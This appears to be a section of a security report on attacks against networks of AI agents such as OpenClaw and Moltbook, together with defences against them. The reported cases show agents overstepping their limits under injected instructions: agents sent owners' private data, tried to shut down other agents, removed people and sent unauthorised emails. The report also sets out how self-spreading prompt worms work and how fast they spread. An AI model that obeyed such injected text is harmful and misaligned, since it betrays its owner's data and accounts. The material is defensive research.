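Trust between agents also has benefits, which *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) measured with chess. Four Gemini 3.1 Pro agents discussed each move and voted on it. Over 20 games, the team's median score for the final position was +198 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) when all four agents were honest and −284.5 when one used the most effective deceptive strategies. When a weak but honest player replaced the deceiver, the team still scored +91, so bad advice alone did much less damage than deception.

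Warning the agents that one of them might be an imposter raised the score by about 430 points, to +145, when there was one. When there was none, the warning lowered the score by about 150 points, to +46.5, and honest agents began accusing each other. The paper recommends leaving detection to a separate program. If the only choice is whether to warn, though, its figures suggest that a warning would help overall when more than roughly a quarter of games have an imposter. This estimate is rough because it relies on medians from 20 games, and it may not apply to forums, where a stranger has less influence than an imposter with a vote on the team.

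### Self-spreading prompts before 2026

A self-spreading prompt copies itself between models, as a computer worm copies itself between machines. It does this by getting a model to include the prompt in output that another model will read.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a study of worms that move between agent platforms, cites two forerunners from 2024. One is Morris II, by Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, which spread between email assistants. An assistant retrieved an email containing a malicious prompt and passed the prompt on in its own message. The experiment used simplified assistants, and the attack stopped once an assistant no longer retrieved the email.

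The other is *Prompt Infection*, in which Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari had prompts copy themselves across groups of connected agents. According to Lupinacci and colleagues, the paper highlighted data theft and fraud among the risks and found that more powerful models carried out the attacks more effectively. A more capable model helps an attacker only if it complies with the injected prompt, and some newer models are much better at recognising injections.

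### The arithmetic of spread

Whether a self-spreading post multiplies or dies out depends on how many further posts each one causes:

R = n × p × q

Here n is the number of agents that read a post, p is the share of readers that comply, and q is the share of compliant agents that repost it. R is the average number of new posts that each post produces, much like the reproduction number of a disease.

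Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 agents read each post, 2% of them comply, and a fifth of those repost it. Each post then leads to an average of R = 200 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.8 further posts. Because R is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 posts, including the first.

If p is 3% instead, R is 1.2 and the chain can grow. If readers respond independently, about 69% of chains with R = 1.2 still die out by chance, but an attacker can start another. Near the threshold, slightly more persuasive wording can therefore make a large difference.

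An attacker can also profit from a chain that dies out, because an agent can reveal its key without reposting anything. In the first example, each post makes four agents comply, so the original post alone would have four victims and an average chain of five posts would have 20.

Under the same formula, injections spread less easily among well-defended models. Closed commercial models followed injections from the open web 0.6% of the time. At that rate, if a fifth of the agents that complied also reposted the injection, a post would need more than 833 readers for R to exceed 1. Neither p nor q is known for Moltbook, although other agents republished versions of Zenity's planted posts.

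The model treats every post and agent alike. On a real forum, a few highly ranked posts get most of the readers. Copies of a post also reach many of the same agents, which may have already complied or may refuse every time. Agents may reword the text as they pass it on, which changes p, and moderators may delete it.

The formula's most important omission is probably memory. It allows for at most one repost per compliant agent, but an agent that has saved the instruction could repost it at every heartbeat. If each agent in the first example posted twice, to different readers each time, R would rise from 0.8 to 1.6.

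### A worm on OpenClaw

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *ClawWorm*) tested a worm that relies on this kind of persistence. An infected agent tried to get another agent to add malicious instructions to AGENTS.md, a file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. It shared a link, recommended a malicious skill or sent the instructions directly in a chat. The instructions were to do something harmful after each restart and to pass the worm on to other agents.

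The researchers ran several OpenClaw agents on one machine and connected them through a simulated chat channel. They counted an attempt as successful only if the victim saved the worm's instructions, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and later passed the worm on in reply to a routine message. The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. MiniMax-M2.5 was the most vulnerable model, at 84%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 78%, GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super at 56% each, and Kimi-K2.5 at 40%.

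Malicious skills worked best, succeeding in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for links. The infected agent could make up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation. Success averaged only about 46% on the first attempt, so much of the worm's success depended on retries. A post that an agent reads once allows no retries, unless the attacker or another infected agent follows up in the comments.

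One version of the attack tried to collect details about the computer, including its environment variables and any API keys in them. It succeeded in 69% of trials, but the researchers only checked that the worm had written a file on the test machine. They didn't test whether it could send a key to an attacker, and they mention stealing credentials only as a possible next step.

A request to reveal keys might succeed much less often. In the paper's own results, success depended on the harmful action, contrary to its claim. When the worm arrived by direct message, GLM-5 complied in 62% of trials if the action was to collect details about the computer, but in only 16% if it was to fetch further commands from the attacker's server.

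The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five steps. The average length was 4.8 for chains that used a skill, 4.1 for links, and 3.0 for direct messages. Links and skills delivered the same text every time, but in direct messages each model reworded the instructions, and a directive from a coordinator could turn into a suggestion from a peer.

An adapted version of the attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separate agent program, so the weakness isn't limited to OpenClaw. It succeeded in 57% of 60 trials using MiniMax-M2.5, while the comparable attack on OpenClaw succeeded in 91% of trials with the same model. Hermes scans new skills for suspicious code and loads their full text only when needed, which made the attack harder but didn't stop it.

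Zhang, Wei and colleagues used these results to project how the worm might spread among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each infected agent would meet five others per round, so n in the formula is 5, and p × q is the success rate from the trials. This gives R values from 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 to 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5. Even if owners cleaned 5% of infected agents per round, the infected share of the network would level off at about 95%.

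That forecast depends much more on the assumptions about contact than on the measured success rates. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per round, an infection lasts 20 rounds on average, and an infected agent meets 100 others in that time. A success rate just above 1% would then keep the worm going. But in the trials, the infected agent could talk to each victim for up to 24 turns, and nobody has shown that agents on a live network have close to 100 such conversations.

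### A chain message in Microsoft's network

In another test on its internal platform, Microsoft Research sent one agent a single message framed as a relay game. The instructions were to send back its owner's private wallet data, choose another agent from the directory and forward the message. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

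Of the experiments on spread, this one is closest to credential theft, because the agents sent private financial data to the attacker. Microsoft doesn't state whether the data included a password or private key. Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so even with perfect compliance R was exactly 1, and the message could circulate without multiplying. Six successes in one chain are too few to estimate how often agents on the platform would comply.

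The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and Microsoft Research doesn't break down the result by model. It also reports that in a simulated marketplace, GPT-4o and two smaller models were vulnerable to injections, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. It contrasts this with the network test, where even GPT-5 struggled. The contrast doesn't prove that networks weaken strong models, because the network test didn't include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used different attacks.

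Other tests showed how agents can change an attack as they pass it on. The researchers told one agent that it was an "onboarding buddy" for another and asked it to report on the other agent's setup. The first agent expanded this into a friendly questionnaire in its own words. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its owner's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. A filter looking for the attacker's original wording would have missed these questions, and the second agent had no sign that an attacker was involved.

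A false accusation spread much further than the relay game. The researchers manipulated one agent into posting that another was behaving suspiciously, and prompted a few others to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented further evidence. A request for keys wouldn't necessarily spread as widely, because it is much easier to get agents to comment on a rumour than to disclose private data.

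Resistance to attacks also spread. One agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This would lower p in the formula over time. Microsoft gives no before-and-after success rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Altered rules and polluted memory

*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that passed on harmful instructions without being asked. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. One researcher persuaded a Kimi agent to help write a constitution for its Discord server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document.

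The researcher then added invented holidays on which the agent was meant to behave in certain ways. The agent followed these rules, tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the server and sent unauthorised emails. It also shared the constitution with other agents without being asked. The attack didn't target credentials, and a single case can't establish a success rate. For the attack to spread further, the next agent would also have to adopt the rules and share them again.

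The same paper describes attacks that failed. In one, the agents identified a broadcast injection as a policy violation. In another case, one agent warned a second that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. Contact between agents can therefore stop an attack as well as spread it.

The heartbeat study tested whether false information lasted in an agent's memory, not whether the agent passed it on. In a more realistic version of the test, the researchers mixed the false posts with ordinary ones and let OpenClaw trim the conversation as usual. Some false information still reached later sessions. The study used a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, and the developers have since proposed removing heartbeats from the conversation record if they found nothing important.

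| Experiment | Agents and models | What the researchers measured | Main result | Were credentials a target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupinacci and colleagues | 18 models from 2025, alone or in a two-agent system | Malware installed | 81% of combinations worked through a peer, 74% through a user | No |
| *AgentWorm* | Several OpenClaw agents, with five models tested in turn | Instructions saved, carried out and passed on | 63% of 2,250 trials | One version collected environment variables but didn't send them out |
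| Heartbeat study | Five OpenClaw agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 | False claims saved, then misleading answers | Up to 91% saved, up to 76% misleading | No |
| *Agents of Chaos*, constitution case | One of six agents, on Kimi K2.5 | Observed behavior, no success rate | The agent obeyed altered rules and shared them | No |
| Microsoft Research, relay game | Six of more than 100 agents, on GPT models | Private data sent and message forwarded | All six complied | Private wallet data |

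### How a live network differs

In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure that the agent received the malicious text. Zenity found that a new post on Moltbook can drop out of view within minutes. Zhang, Wei and colleagues also point out that the many other messages in a busy channel make an attack less prominent. They expect a real worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each step than theirs did.

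The simulated channel had no votes or ranking. Such features could help or hinder a worm, and on Microsoft's platform, votes helped the false accusation spread.

Each set of *AgentWorm* trials used a single model, whereas a live network has a mixture. A worm could still spread through a mixed network. If it could infect only MiniMax-M2.5 agents, and each infected agent met five others at random in a round, R for that round would exceed 1 once MiniMax-M2.5 agents made up about 24% of the network. A worm that stayed in an agent's files for many rounds could spread with an even smaller share.

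Nobody intervened during the *AgentWorm* trials, but a real owner might notice a strange change to an agent's instructions or an unexpected bill. In Microsoft's relay game, the agents' owners paid for more than 100 model calls. But many owners let heartbeats run unattended, so a worm could have hours to spread before anyone looks.

A real attacker also has some advantages over the researchers, who mostly used fixed wordings and stopped after a set number of attempts. An attacker can keep rewriting a post and look for the most vulnerable agents. However, the experiments on spread all date from May 2026 or earlier, so owners may have switched to more resistant models since then.

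## Defences and how well they have been tested

An attack like the one on Ana has to succeed at every step from the post to the stolen key, so a defence can work by blocking any one step. The most dependable defences act at the last step, because an agent can't give away a key it doesn't have, even if a post deceives it. Defences at earlier steps mostly make a successful attack less likely.

### Keeping the key out of the agent's reach

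Encrypting the plaintext files where OpenClaw keeps API keys would protect the keys if someone stole the laptop, but not from a malicious skill or a deceived agent. OpenClaw has to decrypt the keys to use them, and anything that runs with the agent's permissions could then get them. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* recommends delegation instead, in which the owner lets the agent do certain things with an account without giving it the full credentials. Auth0 sells software for this, but its reasoning is sound.

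One form of delegation is a key broker, a separate program that holds the key and makes calls for the agent. The agent sends the broker a request with a placeholder where the key would go. The broker checks that the request is for the right service, adds the real key, sends it and returns only the answer. If a post persuades the agent to publish its settings file, strangers get only the placeholder, which is useless to them. The malicious weather skill that copied owners' settings files would also have got only placeholders.

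The broker has to run where the agent can't read its files or memory, for example under another user account or on another machine. It must also add each key only to requests to the service that issued it, or it could send the key to an attacker's server. The owner has to set this up for every service, and if the broker fails, the agent stops working.

A broker prevents disclosure of the key, but not misuse of the account behind it. Suppose an attacker uses a post to get Ana's agent to write a thousand product reviews with her language-model account and publish them in the thread. The broker receives a valid request from the right agent for the right service, and nothing in the request shows that the idea came from the attacker rather than Ana. However, the misuse lasts only while the agent keeps following the attacker's instructions, whereas a thief with the key could use the account from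 any machine.

Owners can limit this misuse by using keys with a narrow scope, which permit only a few actions each. For example, a key that can only read a calendar can't send mail. But some services don't offer such keys, and even a narrow permission can be dangerous, since a key that can only read mail is enough to steal everything in the mailbox.

They can also use keys that expire quickly. A thief who steals a key at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime on average, or 30 minutes for a one-hour key. That may be enough time if the key's scope is broad, as with the temporary credentials at Amazon. An agent that automatically receives a new key every hour can also leak the new one if the attacker's instruction is still in its notes.

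A spending limit caps the cost of both theft and misuse. If the limit is $5 a day and the owner takes ten days to notice, the attacker can spend at most $50. The service or the broker has to enforce the limit, since writing it into the agent's instructions is not enough. The main objection is that an attacker can use up the budget on purpose and leave the owner without a working agent, but for most owners that is less harmful than an unlimited bill.

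The argument for these measures is based more on how they work than on experiments. There seems to be no published trial comparing thefts from agents with and without a broker.

### Trained resistance and input filters

Earlier in the attack, the model has to treat the post as a task. Developers teach models to resist this by attacking them during training. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which sends a prompt to a GPT model, observes the response, and tries again with a better prompt. OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for some of its largest post-training runs, and now uses it in training its products.

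GPT-Red has also found attacks that copy themselves. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes payloads that, in simulated environments, made GPT agents pursue the attacker's goal and repeat the injection in email replies, files and Slack posts. OpenAI can train later models on such payloads before criminals discover them, but the training covers only the kinds of attack that GPT-Red finds.

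An input filter checks text before it reaches the model. It may be a list of phrases or a second model trained to recognise injections. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter. On Moltbook, a filter would also block many legitimate posts.

An easier measure is to mark strangers' text as untrusted and tell the model to ignore any commands in it. Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026), a service that audits skills, failed a copy of the Moltbook skill in February partly because it neither did this nor cleaned the text. Marking takes almost no effort and probably helps, but the model may still follow commands in marked text.

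Before late 2025, published success rates for filters and similar defences were often far too high. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In the original tests, attacks on most of these defences had almost never succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests had used fixed sets of attacks, so they showed only that a defence could stop attacks its designers already knew.

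Newer models show the same pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises for a request almost never worked any more, and most of the attacks that still worked adjusted to the model's answers. The paper covers jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden help from a model, rather than prompt injection. However, an attacker on a forum can adapt to replies in much the same way.

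### How resistant models were in late 2026

The best models of late 2026 resist most injections, but none resists all of them. The broadest recent comparison is *FrontierBreach*, in which the security company PromptArmor tested 22 models. It added attacks, based on ones it had seen in real use, to long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attackers' goals included stealing data and installing ransomware. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2.

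The margins of error suggest about 200 runs per model, so Gemini's 2.4% would be about five successful attacks. The ranges for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap, so the benchmark doesn't show which is safer. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and designed the test to defeat leading models, so its reported success rates are probably higher than an average attacker would achieve.

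OpenAI measured much lower rates for some of the same models in its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, while PromptArmor measured 33.3%. For direct attacks generated by GPT-Red, OpenAI's figure was about 0.05%, but OpenAI had also used GPT-Red to help train the model, so the rate may be higher for attacks from other sources.

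Cross reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness, meaning about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80%, meaning 4.2% succeeded. Cross took both scores from a blog's reading of OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. If OpenAI used the same test as before, Sol's failure rate fell by about a quarter, while Luna's rose from 2.94% in the GPT-5.6 version.

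| Model | Tester | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | PromptArmor | 4.3% (±2.9) |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | PromptArmor | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| Grok 4.7 | PromptArmor | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | PromptArmor | 50.0% (±7.1) |
| Grok 4.5 | PromptArmor | 91.4% (±4.0) |
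| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks, via Cross | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, indirect attacks, via Cross | 4.20% |

Newer models aren't always safer. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Kimi K3, and more often against the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. This matters for OpenClaw because each agent's owner chooses its model, and some will choose a cheap one for a heartbeat that runs 48 times a day.

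The success rate for a single attempt also understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found in February 2026 that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time when the model used a computer through its graphical interface. Within 200 attempts, the attack had worked in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts, so the attack must have been much less likely to work in some situations than in others. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts worked.

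Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce the share of attacks that succeed. VentureBeat reports that in browser tests against an adaptive attacker, Anthropic's lowest attack success rate for any model without safeguards was 5.9%. With safeguards, only 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. By contrast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported results only for known attacks.

None of the tests used a forum of agents, so these percentages are not the chance that an agent on Moltbook would give away its key. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does cover unintended engagement with messages from outside agents separately from prompt injection. Even at PromptArmor's best rate, 2.4%, a post read by 1,000 agents would have about 24 victims.

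### Separating reading from acting

Another approach is to design the agent so that text from strangers can't determine what it does, even when that text fools the model. CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, divides the work between two models and an ordinary program.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise today's posts and email her the summary. One model sees only her request and writes a plan, which is a short program that fetches the posts, has them summarised and emails her the result. The other model reads the posts and writes the summary, but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. A post containing a request for the settings file can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that opens the file, because the model that reads posts doesn't write the plan.

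The interpreter also records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Before every tool call, it checks this record against fixed rules. A rule could block any public comment containing text from a private file, and it would apply no matter how persuasive a post was.

CaMeL solved 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The loss is fairly small, but someone has to write the rules, and rules that are too strict will keep interrupting the owner. The design also works poorly when the owner wants the agent to follow what it reads. If Ana tells her agent to do whatever a colleague's setup guide recommends, the plan has to depend on the guide. An owner can still use CaMeL for most tasks and approve the steps in the rest by hand.

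Meta's Agents Rule of Two, also from October 2025, is easier to apply. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities: taking in untrusted text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. A person should supervise any agent that needs all three. Ana's agent has all three at every heartbeat. She could comply by using a separate agent for Moltbook, with no access to her mail, files or other keys.

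Meta's rule resembles Willison's trifecta but covers harmful actions as well as data theft. Willison objected that even two of the abilities can be dangerous, since an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without access to private data. Another weakness is that the rule covers only a single session, while forum text can reach later sessions through an agent's memory. An owner should therefore treat notes that came from strangers as untrusted text too.

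### Separate identities, signatures and approval

Agents that work together need a way to tell whose request they are handling. The simplest measure is to give each agent its own account, with only the rights its task requires. If an agent misbehaves, its owner can identify it and shut it off without stopping the others. Separate accounts with separate rights would have stopped the pull-request attack at Google.

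A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message. The sender uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature from the exact text. The recipient uses the sender's public key, which anyone may have, to check that the signature matches the text. The check fails if anyone has changed even a single character.

If agents on Moltbook had signed their posts, other agents could have rejected the live post that Wiz altered through the site's open database, because the signature would no longer have matched the text. This works only if the signing key is kept outside the database that the intruder controls.

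A valid signature doesn't show that a message is safe. An agent that has obeyed an injection will sign the attacker's words with its own key, and the signature will be valid. It will also be valid if a thief has stolen the agent's signing key, or if the agent's owner is the attacker. Tran describes attackers using hijacked agents to fake widespread agreement, and signatures could make that agreement more convincing.

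An old message also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could resend a payment request that Ana's agent once signed. To prevent this, the signed text should include the recipient, a time limit and a number that the recipient accepts only once.

For dangerous actions, a person can be the final check, but only if the agent can't produce the approval itself. Lisichkin showed that a comment saying a maintainer has agreed is worthless when the agent can edit comments. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar weakness in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked but didn't check that the click was real. Researchers at Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's mail and documents. This happened silently if the user had allowed Claude to act without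 asking.

It is safer for a separate program to show the owner the exact action, for instance on their phone, and to accept approval for that action only. If the agent then changes the recipient or the amount, it needs a new approval. People soon stop reading prompts that appear too often, so an owner should reserve them for rare and costly steps, such as paying someone new. If such a step came up during a 3 a.m. heartbeat, it would have to wait until the owner woke up, which makes an unattended agent somewhat less convenient.

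### Google's advice for its Agent Development Kit

On 17 August 2026, two weeks after Pillar published the flaw in the Agent Development Kit's repository, Google gave developers a worked example of several of these defences. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) built a customer-service agent that issues refunds and runs short programs to calculate them. In their scenario, a customer with a $149 order asks for a $10,000 refund and tells the agent to print its environment variables.

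Saboo and Dong point out that a rule against large refunds in the agent's instructions is not a security boundary, because an injection can override it. They put three protections outside the model instead:

- Every agent signs its changes to the database with its own key, which stays inside secure hardware. The agent can request a signature but never holds the key.
- Code written by the agent runs in a sandbox with no network connection, little memory and a five-second time limit.
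- A gateway checks incoming prompts, outgoing answers and database changes against fixed rules.

The signature wouldn't stop the $10,000 refund, because a deceived agent would sign it. It would expose an intruder who later changed the amount in the database, and show which agent made a bad change. The free demonstration version is weaker because it replaces the hardware with a secret that the agent and the database share. Anyone who can check such a signature can also forge one, so it can't prove whether the agent or the database made it.

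The sandbox protects the keys because the program runs in a fresh container that doesn't inherit the main machine's environment variables, and it can't send anything to an outside server. But the program's output goes back to the agent, so a secret that a developer put into the sandbox could still appear in an answer to the customer.

The gateway's rules vary in strength. Some look for well-known attack phrases and recognisable key formats, so they miss attacks and keys that don't match their patterns. The limit on refunds could be much stronger. The demonstration ties it to the amount of a single order, but a real shop could check each refund against the order's record, and the wording of a message would not affect the result.

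Saboo and Dong provide automated tests to check that the rules still work after the developer changes a prompt or a model. They don't report how often new attacks get through. Their advice is for companies that build an agent for one narrow job. Fixed rules are harder to write for a personal agent like Ana's, because she can give it any kind of task.

### Irregular's three proposals

Irregular wrote its proposals for OpenClaw and Moltbook, so they are closer to Ana's situation. It recommends running agents in short-lived sandboxes, with signed skills and a list of permissions for each skill.

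A short-lived sandbox keeps an agent away from the owner's main files and is deleted after use, along with anything an attacker has left in it. Irregular acknowledges that this isn't enough if the agent takes powerful keys into the sandbox, so it adds narrow, short-lived credentials and approval for sensitive actions. Personal agents are useful partly because they remember things, but if the owner saves the agent's notes from one sandbox to the next, a stranger's instruction can survive in them.

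Signed skills would let owners check that a skill came from a known developer and that nobody had altered it. This would make it harder for attackers to imitate popular tools, as the ClawHavoc campaign did. Irregular acknowledges that signing does not stop hostile posts, and adds that actions that are safe individually can still do harm in combination.

The list of permissions, or manifest, states what a skill may do. Irregular's example is a weather skill that may contact one weather service and may not write to local files. If a post persuades the agent to exceed these permissions, the software blocks the action and records it. A manifest would have stopped the fake weather tool from sending keys to another address. A Moltbook skill is harder to restrict because it needs permission to post comments, which can contain keys. The manifest would also have to prevent the skill from reading private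 files, and the software would have to track which skill each of the agent's actions belongs to.

Irregular reports no tests of these measures and doesn't claim that they would make agents invulnerable.

### Rate limits, duplicate checks and recalls

Network operators can act before any agent reads an attack. Rate limits restrict how often an account can post, so their effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open more accounts. In January 2026, Moltbook had almost no barrier to opening accounts. The AI Times' *Security Researcher Exposes Critical Moltbook Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Gal Nagli's agent registered 500,000 accounts in a single run.

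Duplicate detection can stop the crudest floods of posts, but Zenity Labs got past it by varying the wording of its posts. A network can compare the meaning of posts instead of their exact text, but this could also flag honest agents, which often write very similar posts.

Most of what a scanner flags may be harmless, which is also the problem with the counts of injected posts. Moltbook could still use a scanner to hold suspicious posts until a person had checked them. A false alarm would then delay an honest agent's post by a few hours, but the agent would keep its account.

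A network could record which agents fetched each post and send them a recall notice if it deletes the post as harmful. The agent's harness should handle the notice and remove the post's text from saved conversations and notes, because if the model handled it, attackers could use fake notices to inject instructions. Signing the notices would help, since the agent only needs to know that they came from the network. A recall would still miss anything from the post that the agent had written down in its own words.

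Warnings from other agents can fill some of the gap, but they reach only agents that read them in time.

### What Moltbook and OpenClaw have changed

Moltbook introduced most of its known controls, such as posting limits and the puzzle for posters, in February 2026, before Meta bought it. It is unclear what Meta has added against injection. Moltbook's count of human-verified agents helps outsiders estimate how many owners there are, but a verified owner can still publish an attack.

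OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, changed more. ThreatCluster's *OpenClaw 2.0 Update Enhances Security Controls Amid Scrutiny* (2026) lists improvements to how OpenClaw handles secrets, isolates agents and manages plugins. But the secret store doesn't encrypt saved keys, and the new shared sessions have no network or file-system boundaries. The sandbox is still off by default, and many people who install OpenClaw because version 2.0 is easier to install probably won't turn the sandbox on.

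### One hostile post and two agents

The invented post described earlier offers help to any agent that replies with its settings file. Ana's agent keeps her language-model key in that file, and her account has no spending limit. Ben runs the same software and model, but his key is in a broker on another machine, with a spending limit of $5 a day.

Both agents fetch the post at the next heartbeat, and both are equally likely to follow its instructions, since a broker doesn't make a model any better at resisting them. Suppose both follow them. Ana's agent publishes a working key. A thief copies it within minutes and spends $300 a day until Ana sees the $3,000 bill ten days later. Ben's agent publishes a placeholder, which is useless to the thief.

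The attacker reads the replies and tries again, this time asking Ben's agent to write advertisements and post them in the thread. The agent obeys, and the broker passes on its requests until they reach the daily limit. If Ben also takes ten days to notice, he loses at most $50, and his agent does little work for him in that time.

| | Ana: key in a file | Ben: broker and capped key |
|---|---|---|
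| Does the agent obey the post? | Yes | Yes |
| What does it publish? | A working key | A placeholder |
| What can the attacker do next? | Use the key from any machine | Ask the agent to make requests |
| Cost after ten days | $3,000 | At most $50 |
| What must the owner do? | Cancel the key, check the agent's notes | Check the agent's notes |

Ben's broker protects only his language-model key. If his Moltbook key is in an ordinary file, his agent can still publish that key and lose its account. If an attacker writes a post asking for his latest emails instead of a key, his agent can copy them into a comment as easily as Ana's can, unless he uses a separate agent for Moltbook that can't open his mail.
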